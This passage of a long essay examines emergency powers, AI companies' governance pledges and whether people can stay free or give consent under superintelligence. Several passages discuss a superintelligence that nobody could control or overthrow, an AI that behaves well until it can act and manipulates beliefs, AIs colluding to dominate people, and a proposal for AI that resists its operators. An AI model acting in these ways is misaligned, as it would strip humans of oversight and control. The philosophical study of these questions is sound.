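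His cases are all American, and the twentieth century gave governments plenty of other reasons to grow, such as pensions. The ratchet also fails quite often. Food rationing and nearly all price controls ended within a couple of years of the Second World War. They bothered voters and businesses every day, whereas few people notice an unused power that remains in law.

Expiry dates are meant to keep temporary powers from becoming permanent. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act a limit of about four years, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, section 215, let the government demand business records. Congress extended it nine times between 2005 and 2019, counting stopgaps of a few weeks. If each vote had carried only an 80% chance of renewal, the chance of nine renewals in a row would have been about 13%, so renewal was evidently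 more likely than that.

The expiry dates did some good in the end. From 2006 the government secretly used section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Until Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, exposed this in 2013, legislators kept voting to extend the power while most of the public did not know how the government was using it. In 2014 an official oversight board reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to act. Legislators let the section lapse for a day, then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. The section expired in March 2020 after the two houses failed to agree on another renewal, although agencies could still use it in investigations that had begun earlier.

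France's experience was similar. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It ended in 2017, once legislators had copied several of its powers into ordinary law.

Larger comparisons mostly support Higgs's worry. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the chance in a normal year were 4%, for example, it would rise to 7%, and most emergencies would still do no lasting damage. The crisis itself may also explain some of the link, since a civil war harms democracy whether or not the president declares an emergency.

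In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency clauses in constitutions. They found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had stronger emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters. They had expected the opposite, and they think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Basic rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

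The Covid pandemic was the largest recent test. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported in *Democracy under Lockdown* (2020) that democracy and human rights had worsened in 80 of 192 countries. *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, examined 144 countries for violations of democratic standards, such as censorship or emergency laws with no time limit, and found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. This doesn't mean that lockdowns failed, because a government could close restaurants without violating these standards.

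Nearly every country had lifted its lockdown by early 2023. Even China did so in December 2022, after street protests and while its economy was suffering. Each week of lockdown reduced governments' tax revenue and popularity, so rulers had their own reasons to end it.

Governments kept powers longer when they lost nothing by keeping them. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no end date. He gave up that power in June, took a similar one in November and, when the pandemic no longer justified it in 2022, declared a new emergency because of the war in Ukraine. Restrictions imposed for the sake of AI could be lifted or could last. A ban on criticising data centres might last, for example, because a government would lose little by keeping it and might gain a lot.

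### OpenAI's profit cap and computing pledge

The main promises about AI so far concern safety and sharing profits more than liberty, but they still give some idea of who could make an AI developer keep its word.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment and capped the return to its first investors at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, to use for everyone's benefit. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI planned to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years.

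In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

In a simplified example, investors who put in $1 billion under the original cap could take out at most $100 billion.

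| Company's total payout | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse if it does spectacularly well. Most of the promise's value lay in the case where OpenAI built AGI and made a fortune. That case also matters most to anyone giving something up now for a share later.

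The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, could have challenged the change in court. They had already pressed OpenAI over an earlier plan under which the non-profit would have lost control of the company. In the final deal, the foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. The attorneys general therefore protected the non-profit's control but allowed OpenAI to remove the cap. Members of the public had no right to sue over either. The deal may not be final. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it for the sake of a stock-market listing.

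In July 2023, OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then on a new team, which would try to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, from about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not said how fast it would hand over the computing power, it published no accounts that would have let anyone check, and nobody outside the company could have enforced the promise.

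### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic promised that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, would choose most of the company's directors. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, notes that the company had until September 2027 to give the trust a board majority and announced that majority on 14 April 2026.

The trust's majority didn't last long. One of its directors resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie. Nobody had taken away the trust's right to fill the seat, but the trust had not used it.

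Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public, keeps the trust's right to elect and remove most directors. It also gives the seven co-founders a single new special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described this as the first extra voting power for the company's leaders.

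According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Ordinary shareholders will generally have no effect on any vote. This shields Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut corners on safety, but it also leaves those investors unable to correct founders and trustees who do so themselves.

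The trust is weaker than its control of the board suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore act mainly by choosing directors. Fortune reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Investors, founders and employees are also the people most likely to disagree with the trust about money. Some way to remove bad trustees is still worth having, because a trust that nobody could change would itself be a small form of lock-in.

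According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, even if the trust's share ended up with somebody who didn't care about the company's mission. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

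### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. That summer, several of the companies had disclosed AI agents breaking into other people's systems. The six companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws might make sense later.

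Trump called the AI developers' safety commitments "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

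The accord had no dates at first. In October a government task force began work, told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the companies accepted deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

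None of these dates has passed yet, so nobody knows whether the companies will meet them. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, which makes this promise easier to check than OpenAI's computing pledge was. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could hire one on 30 December, give it very little access and still keep its promise.

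The government could punish a company that ignores the accord, since it buys AI and controls exports. But Trump would decide whether to do so, and he wants the companies to police themselves. Congress could turn the promises into law, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

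## Freedom under a benevolent superintelligence

The people who promise freedom after AGI might be unable to deliver it, even if they try to keep their word. Suppose AGI leads to a superintelligence that cures diseases, ends poverty and mostly leaves people alone, but that nobody could stop if it chose to do otherwise. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that people might then survive only at the computers' "sufferance", and that if they were lucky the computers would keep them as pets.

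Many researchers who worry about superintelligent AI try to make sure it will be kind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that its kindness would not make people free.

### Pettit's three conditions

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who revived it from ancient Rome. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that

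1. it has the capacity to interfere,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Having power over people makes them less free even if the power is never used, as with the estate owner who could lock his gate against the cyclist. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, having a master made you unfree, and that their standard example was a slave with a kind and gentle master.

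Power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people understand them. Taxation interferes with people, but it need not be domination if citizens can effectively contest it. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason". A government therefore has to listen to citizens' arguments, and if its own arguments don't convince them, they must be able to check its power, as a last resort by overthrowing it.

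In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a September seminar, Pettit (2026) counts someone as a dominated person only if she lacks secure control over her basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. Her protection need only be strong enough for her to pass the "eyeball test", which means she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A slave who is too brave to be afraid still fails the test, because he has good reason to be afraid.

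### Sparrow's argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People should want to be free.
2. A person is free only if no agent dominates her.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere arbitrarily in their important choices, even if it never does.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's important choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

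Sparrow devotes most of his argument to the fourth step. He argues that an AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He sees some merit in the reply that the AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a government department working for a legislature. But if people objected to what it was doing and it disagreed, it might listen to their reasons without having to act on them. They couldn't overthrow it if, as researchers who worry about AI friendliness generally assume, a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to control it.

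Sparrow argues that even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to hurt anyone, people would still depend on its will, because it could hurt them if it wanted to. He thinks they would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine so limited would count as a genuine agent. The limit would also fix the AI's idea of people's interests, which might later differ from their own.

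Sparrow admits that the guarantee pushes republican ideas to their limits, and his case is least convincing here. Suppose the estate owner were so fond of the cyclist that he would never lock the gate. She would still depend on his affection. If surgeons had made him incapable of wanting to lock it, it would be much less clear what she depended on. (She might depend on the surgeons.)

The eyeball test gives a clearer result. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence much as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and to struggle to make plans while wondering how it will react. A very clever AI might put everyone at ease, but they would still have good reason to defer to it.

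The last step needs more support than Sparrow gives it. Freedom is one good thing among several, so losing it is a reason against building superintelligence but not a decisive one. Sparrow partly accepts this, since he says the benefits would have to be "spectacular" and allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. Bostrom's 1,400 extra years of life might well be spectacular enough. The argument also applies only to an AI that people can't control, so it isn't an objection to an AGI that they can reliably switch off.

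### Would the argument rule out God?

Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) uses an analogy to explain why it matters whether Sparrow is right about the best case. People board planes despite the small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds.

Luck then replaces the friendly superintelligence in Sparrow's argument with God, understood as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being who may never intervene in the world. If the argument works for the AI, it seems to show that people should not want God to exist either. Luck looks for a difference that would spare God and considers four:

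- **Goodness.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a benevolent dictator.
- **Consultation.** God might ask people what they wanted first, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed.
- **Fixed desires.** Sparrow doubts that something incapable of certain desires is a real agent. A perfectly good God could not want to do wrong, yet philosophers generally still regard God as an agent.
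- **Equality.** People can't look God in the eye as an equal.

None of the four separates the two cases. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, which Luck thinks may surprise people who share Pettit's idea of freedom. Some people do hope this, including the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who said so in *The Last Word* (1997). The comparison gives someone who agrees with Nagel no reason to reject Sparrow's argument.

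Another difference, which Luck doesn't discuss, is that God is good by definition, while companies would have to build a good AI under pressure from competitors and then find out whether they had succeeded. A person could therefore be glad if a perfectly good ruler existed and still refuse to let anyone try to build one.

Luck rejects the first step, arguing that people should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as they can be while something can still stop them for the right reasons. In Luck's example, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let them, while one that could dominate them would step in. The second future is plainly better. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have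 some power to dominate their children, because without it the children would lose care and intimacy that matter more than being free of that power.

The alien example supports less power than a superintelligence would have. Pettit's basic liberties are choices that everyone can make at the same time, so nobody has a basic liberty to exterminate their neighbours. An AI that could only prevent extermination would leave basic liberties intact, but Luck's AI could interfere in anything. The comparison with parents fails for adults, as Luck partly acknowledges. Parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and until then courts can remove children from cruel parents.

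Luck accepts that people would lose non-domination, but argues that they would keep most of their negative freedom because the right kind of AI would interfere as little as possible. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and claims only that the loss of freedom would not be bad if it were.

### An AI that only carries out decisions

Sparrow's argument would not apply if the AI had no will of its own. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm could even reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm doesn't want anything, leaves less to officials' discretion, and doesn't treat people worse because of hunger or a bad mood. But they add that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, citizens need to be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions. Otherwise,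 it may just pass on the will of the people who made it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes a similar point about a self-driving car that won't exceed a set speed. The car limits the driver, but the people who chose its rules are the ones who may be coercing her. An obedient superintelligence would therefore protect the freedom of whoever gave the orders, and everyone else would be free only if they could control those people.

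A constitutional veto over a superintelligence might not stop it from dominating the public. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an arrangement designed to be about as safe as possible. The superintelligence at least tries to do its job, has authority over only a few matters, and needs regular reauthorisation, and humans have a legal right to suspend or dissolve it. Rost concludes that it would still dominate them. Legislators can control a central bank because they can judge roughly how well it is doing and change its instructions. If humans can't understand what a superintelligence is doing, or make it obey when it refuses, a legal right to overrule it gives them little protection. Voters can replace officials who dominate them, but replacing one superintelligence with another would leave in place the gap in ability that causes the domination.

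Rost finds that the overseers can't oversee the AI, but this follows partly from the assumption that it is far more capable than they are. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Commission, so not everything fails them. That is true, but the conclusion still applies only if the gap in capability is as large as Rost assumes. Rost thinks philosophers need a new account of what it would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable.

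A veto that nobody uses would be hard to interpret, because people might be content or the AI might have arranged things so that they never think of using it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the AI's behaviour can't show which is true, and that an AI aligned only to people's welfare would have no reason to prefer the first unless it also valued their informed control for its own sake. The paper also notes that a human right to overrule the AI at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary power, so people would be wronging the AI if it were the kind of being that domination can wrong.

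### Friederich on obedient AI

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that an AI aligned to its operators, meaning one that always tries to do what they want, would endanger liberal democracy. Its intelligence would give them more power than any existing weapon or surveillance system. They might use it to defeat other countries or set up a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A dictator might also hand over more and more decisions to the AI until it was in control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes up this argument and suggests that no human can be trusted with so much power.

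Friederich distinguishes this danger, which lasts as long as obedient AI exists, from the danger of an AI that pursues the wrong goals, which mostly disappears once researchers learn how to make AI obey. Even if the first operators are decent, they may change or be replaced, so he thinks disaster is almost certain eventually. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 2% a year, for example, the total chance would reach 64% over 50 years and 87% over a century. But if better institutions halved the yearly chance every ten years, the total would never go above about a third, which is still a terrible risk but not close to certain.

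Friederich doubts that it would be enough to give only elected leaders access to the AI, under strict rules. The AI would help a leader who broke the rules, like an army loyal to the president instead of the constitution. He proposes that liberal democracies aim for AGI that is deliberately *not* aligned to its operators. It would respect human and civil rights, promote human welfare, and resist any person or group that tried to take it over. He calls this an "intergenerational social project" and describes people and AI as living in symbiosis.

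He uses existing institutions as models. Universities have academic freedom partly so that powerful people can't direct their research. Energy systems serve everyone and can be publicly or privately owned. A constitutional court can refuse an elected leader. The AI might also acquire some preferences of its own, perhaps about art or how people organise their economies, and people would accommodate these in return for its help.

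Friederich's proposal protects people from domination by other people, but it exposes them to domination by the AI itself, which is Sparrow's worry. An AI that can refuse a would-be dictator can also refuse the voters. Constitutional judges are constrained because they retire, legislators can amend the constitution, and judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings. A superintelligent court might escape all of these limits. Making the AI more obedient gives its operators more power over everyone else, while making it more independent gives it more power over everyone, including its operators. Careful design could ease this conflict, for instance by requiring many separate groups to agree before anyone can change the AI, but neither Friederich nor Sparrow shows how to remove it.

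### Many AIs instead of one

A society with many AIs might avoid having one master. The essay *plurality and 6pack care* proposes small AIs with separate jobs, called *kami* after the spirits of Japanese tradition. One might simulate proteins and another share results between laboratories, but none would have the unlimited goal of curing cancer. Each would have a limited scope and budget. Rost also suggests several superintelligences could check one another.

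Small AIs with real limits might never become powerful enough to dominate anyone, so relying on them could preserve both non-domination and collective self-determination. It might also produce cures more slowly, which would disappoint people who want to restrict freedom to get them sooner. Several superintelligences, by contrast, would each be far stronger than people, so people would be safe only as long as the AIs kept one another in check.

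Pettit's work suggests a way to tell whether competing AIs would dominate people together. He imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists. They dominate her as a group if each knows the others would support him in telling her to leave. In the same way, the AIs would dominate people as a group if each knew the others would let it do as it liked. Competition over customers or territory wouldn't prevent that. At least some of the AIs would need a reason to defend people's liberties, and people would need a way to make them do so. Friederich doubts that a balance between several powerful AIs would last, and points out that some operators could run their own tyrannies in the meantime.

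### If another kind of freedom matters more

Many philosophers think Pettit's standard is too demanding. Your neighbours could in principle band together and attack you, so it might seem that nobody is ever free from domination. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes an alternative, a version of negative freedom associated with Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others, in which people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is.

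The two views disagree about a friendly superintelligence. Suppose an elected government has a 10% chance each year of wrongly interfering in one of your important choices, while the AI's chance is 0.1%. If freedom depends on the likelihood of interference, you are much freer under the AI. Pettit would say you are freer under the government if you have an effective way to contest what it does. As Goldwater explains, Pettit thinks slavery makes people unfree by its nature, while Carter and Kramer think it depends on whether anyone is likely to interfere with them.

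Pettit has a good answer to the problem of the neighbours. They might form a hostile group, but until they do, there is no agent that can choose to attack you. A superintelligence would already exist and know what it could do, so this answer defends ordinary freedom but not the freedom of people living under a superintelligence.

Some people might still welcome a benevolent superintelligence's rule. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma. He could escape it by conceding that domination doesn't limit your freedom if you regard it as consistent with your own best interests. People who were happy to live under a friendly AI might then lose no freedom.

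The likelihood view is most persuasive for people who are already dominated. A woman who lives under a dictator and has a violent husband would gain a great deal if a benevolent superintelligence restrained both. She would still have a master, but a far better one, and it would be odd to claim that her situation had not improved. Pettit himself treats domination as a matter of degree.

But people in this position would need to know the likelihood, and good behaviour would be weak evidence, because a hostile AI waiting for a chance to act would behave well too. An AI might also influence what people think and want so that it doesn't have to interfere openly. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, but the victims may not notice them. Hamilton argues that this is already a problem with advertising and social media algorithms, which shape what users do and believe, while users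 have little power over the companies responsible.

Sparrow suspects that negative freedom appeals to people who write about friendly AI partly because technology companies and investors fund some of them and that conception of freedom ignores the funders' power. He may be right about their motives, but that wouldn't make their view of freedom false.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose work Pettit discusses at length, thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior. Only a human being can be someone's superior in his sense, so a superintelligence couldn't make anyone its inferior, but the people who operate it could become other people's superiors. On his view, an obedient AI is therefore much more worrying than an independent one.

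The outlook is most hopeful for positive freedom. A superintelligence could provide the health, money and knowledge that people need to direct their own lives, though they would still have to do so themselves. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about designing AI to help people flourish, raises the questions of when such an AI may override a person's stated wishes for her long-term good and who should define that good. If a healthy adult wants to climb a dangerous mountain and the AI hides her boots, she will probably live longer, but she has lost some control over her life. An AI that gave her better equipment and honest advice would increase her positive freedom without taking away that control.

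### What anyone could still promise

If Sparrow is right, nobody can honestly promise non-domination after an uncontrollable superintelligence arrives. Elections and courts might make a government keep its word, but they could not bind the AI. People who accepted restrictions until then would give up some of their power over their rulers for a few years, and afterwards they would have no power over the strongest ruler. They might get long lives, wealth and very little interference in return. That could be worth having, but they would be trading one kind of freedom for others, so calling it delayed freedom would be misleading. It would be more honest to promise to stop at AI that people can still control.

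Sparrow's problem would remain even if a country reached superintelligence without restrictions such as jailing critics or postponing elections, because its people would still have a master.

If he is wrong, what follows depends on why. If freedom only requires that interference be unlikely, the promise can be kept, and people should ask how likely the AI is to stay friendly. If Luck is right that some domination is acceptable, they should ask whether developers can build the right kind of dominator, and hurrying would make a mistake more likely. If the AI simply obeys, people's freedom will depend on who gives the orders and whether anyone can remove them, which is one more reason not to suspend elections while the AI is being developed.

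## Must the public consent?

A few companies, encouraged by some governments, are deciding to build superintelligence. Whatever kind they build, almost nobody who has to live with it will have agreed to it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) argues that this is wrong even if the project might do a great deal of good.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so almost any passenger would say no.

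Häggström compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released the day after the date on the paper. He sees three differences: nobody knows the probability of disaster with a new AI model, the stakes are far larger, and the taxi driver at least asked. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

The difference in stakes helps his argument less than he suggests, because the benefits are larger too. A 1% chance of losing 40 years takes about five months off a passenger's life on average, in return for five minutes. In Bostrom's model, the same risk could add more than a thousand years. A passenger who was bleeding to death might well tell the driver to jump, but the driver would still have to ask, particularly if the other passengers were healthy.

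### The Faust parameter

Some risks are too small to require consent. Häggström wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. The threshold for requiring consent must therefore be somewhere above that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calling the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI their *Faust parameter*, after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that humanity faces other dangers and that AI might save it from them.

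Häggström doesn't give his own figure for the present risk, but he thinks it is well above 10% and that developers should have to show it is small. He notes that even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 2% chance would amount to 160 million. He doesn't treat such calculations as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

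He also warns against applying the same limit to every new model. If each release has a 2% chance of ending humanity, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% risk, the total risk is 18% after 10 releases and exceeds 50% after 35. The big developers could easily release that many models between them in a couple of years. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting the risk of each to about one in 1,700.

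The risks of successive releases may not be independent. If they all depend on one unknown, such as whether a common training method makes models safe, then 35 harmless releases are good evidence that the next will be harmless. But this evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable than the earlier ones. Either way, someone who accepted a 2% risk once has not agreed to take it again every few weeks.

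A Faust parameter also describes only the risk one person would accept. If Aaronson's limit is 2% and his neighbour's is 0.01%, they can't both have their way, because any AI that endangers one endangers the other.

### Vetoes and majorities

Medicine deals with such differences through informed consent. A doctor explains the operation, and the patient can refuse it. Häggström borrows a dilemma from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about extending this rule to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, no large project can go ahead. If each of a town's 10,000 residents is 99.9% likely to agree to a new dam, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000. But any weaker rule, in Hansson's words, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so he thinks it shouldn't be called informed consent.

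Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich. He concludes that the medical rule doesn't fit and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom and Amodei, he specifies that developers should have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

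This doesn't escape Hansson's dilemma. If 60% of the world agreed, more than three billion people would still face a risk they had refused. What Häggström calls collective consent is really a fair way of deciding when actual consent is impossible. A higher threshold would protect the minority better, but it would bring back the veto problem. At 90%, any group of just over 800 million people could block the project.

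It also matters which side needs a supermajority. Suppose 58% of voters oppose building superintelligence. Development has to stop if developers need 60% support to go ahead, but it continues if opponents need 60% to stop it. Häggström puts the burden on the developers. The best reason for this is that people can usually reverse a delay, but not extinction or the arrival of an AI that nobody can control.

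*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted online in 2023, makes a more personal case for consent. Its author, who is nearsighted, would object to being drugged in an alley and given laser eye surgery, even if the operation went perfectly, because the surgeon would have taken away the choice. The author then imagines a developer about to launch a well-behaved AGI while all eight billion people file past, each with a gun and permission to shoot. The author guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person passed, because people disagree so deeply about what the world should be like.

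A commenter replied that this argument would also condemn industrialisation, which changed everyone's life without a vote and made most people much better off. The commenter prefers a society in which people may build and sell technology as long as they obey the law. This is a good objection to requiring consent for every invention, and the essay accepts that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on each one. But governments could see what factories did and then respond by banning child labour and cleaning up rivers, sometimes after decades of harm. Asking for consent beforehand matters more when people may have no chance to respond afterwards.

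### People who die while others decide

Someone could reply that the status quo kills people without their consent too. If superintelligence could save them, waiting for a majority to consent looks like letting some people condemn others to death.

The usual answer is that people need permission for what they do to others, but not for what they fail to prevent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her, while one who respects her refusal doesn't, even if she dies. This answer works for a company that decides not to build superintelligence, but it works less well for a government that forbids willing developers to build it, since the government would be keeping a possible cure from people who want it. Neither building nor forbidding is neutral, so both need some authority. The deaths already occurring therefore give a reason to let people vote for superintelligence, but they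 don't give developers a right to go ahead without asking the public.

Bostrom's comparison to surgery also suggests that the public must consent, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, although Bostrom accepted in the online discussion that the patient would presumably decide.

Doctors may operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and can't safely wait. Governments can ask the public, though, and doing so need not cause any deaths. They could hold a vote while developers were still building the system, so that only a refusal would cause a delay.

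### Who should decide

It is hard to say who could consent to advanced AI development on humanity's behalf. The simplest candidates are the citizens of the countries building AI, since they elect the governments that can regulate it. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and China, the other leading country, doesn't hold free national elections. A vote in the United States could permit its government to impose sacrifices on Americans, but not to risk the lives of people in other countries, such as Nigeria.

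Many democratic theorists think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For superintelligence that means everyone, as Häggström holds, but nobody knows how to ask them all. Freedom House classes only about a fifth of the world's people as living in free countries, so a world majority would have to include billions whose governments might not let them vote honestly. The United Nations could hold a vote, but each government would get one vote, so Tuvalu would count as much as India.

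Future people may have the most to gain or lose, but nobody can ask for their consent. Someone could speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales, but would have to guess their wishes. Most would presumably want humanity to survive. It is less clear how much they would want to delay AI development, since some of them might live just too early to receive cures that AI could help develop.

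People could also leave the decision to experts. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better may therefore rule. An engineer may know best whether a bridge will hold, but that doesn't entitle her to decide whether the town should build it. Scientists could estimate the risk from superintelligence, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept.

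*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which is often used to defend majority decisions. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large electorate will almost certainly be right. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 49% chance. The theorem doesn't apply to voters who rely on the same misleading news, because they don't judge independently. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer. There may be one about whether an AI is safe, but perhaps not about whether 1,400 years of life are worth a 2% risk of extinction.

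### Elections, assemblies and referendums

An election gives particular people the authority to decide and lets voters remove them later, but it is a poor way to find out what voters think about one issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that only 31% of American adults approve of how President Trump is dealing with AI. He opposes slowing AI down, so his supporters could still say that the public chose speed by electing him. But voters who disapproved had no obvious alternative, since 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

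A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, question experts and discuss an issue over several weekends or months. It can show what a cross-section of the public would think after learning about AI. Its members have no authority to accept a risk for anybody else, but their recommendations can inform a decision by people who do. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and the next year 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. In 2021, organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change. A similar assembly on AI could include people whose governments would never allow a free vote.

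A referendum can settle a single question with authority. Austria held one in 1978 on whether to start up a nuclear power station it had built at Zwentendorf. Voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and the station never opened. A public can therefore stop a technology even after spending heavily on it. But the vote bound only Austria, and Czechoslovakia went on to run reactors near the border.

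In *Crossed Wires*, a February 2026 Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a public vote on AI but admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper." Wording the question is a serious difficulty because people disagree about what superintelligence is and might not recognise a model that reached it, whereas the Zwentendorf vote concerned a single building. A workable question might name something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in training. Voters would also need to know what restrictions came with each answer, because someone could want superintelligence and still refuse to give up free speech for it.

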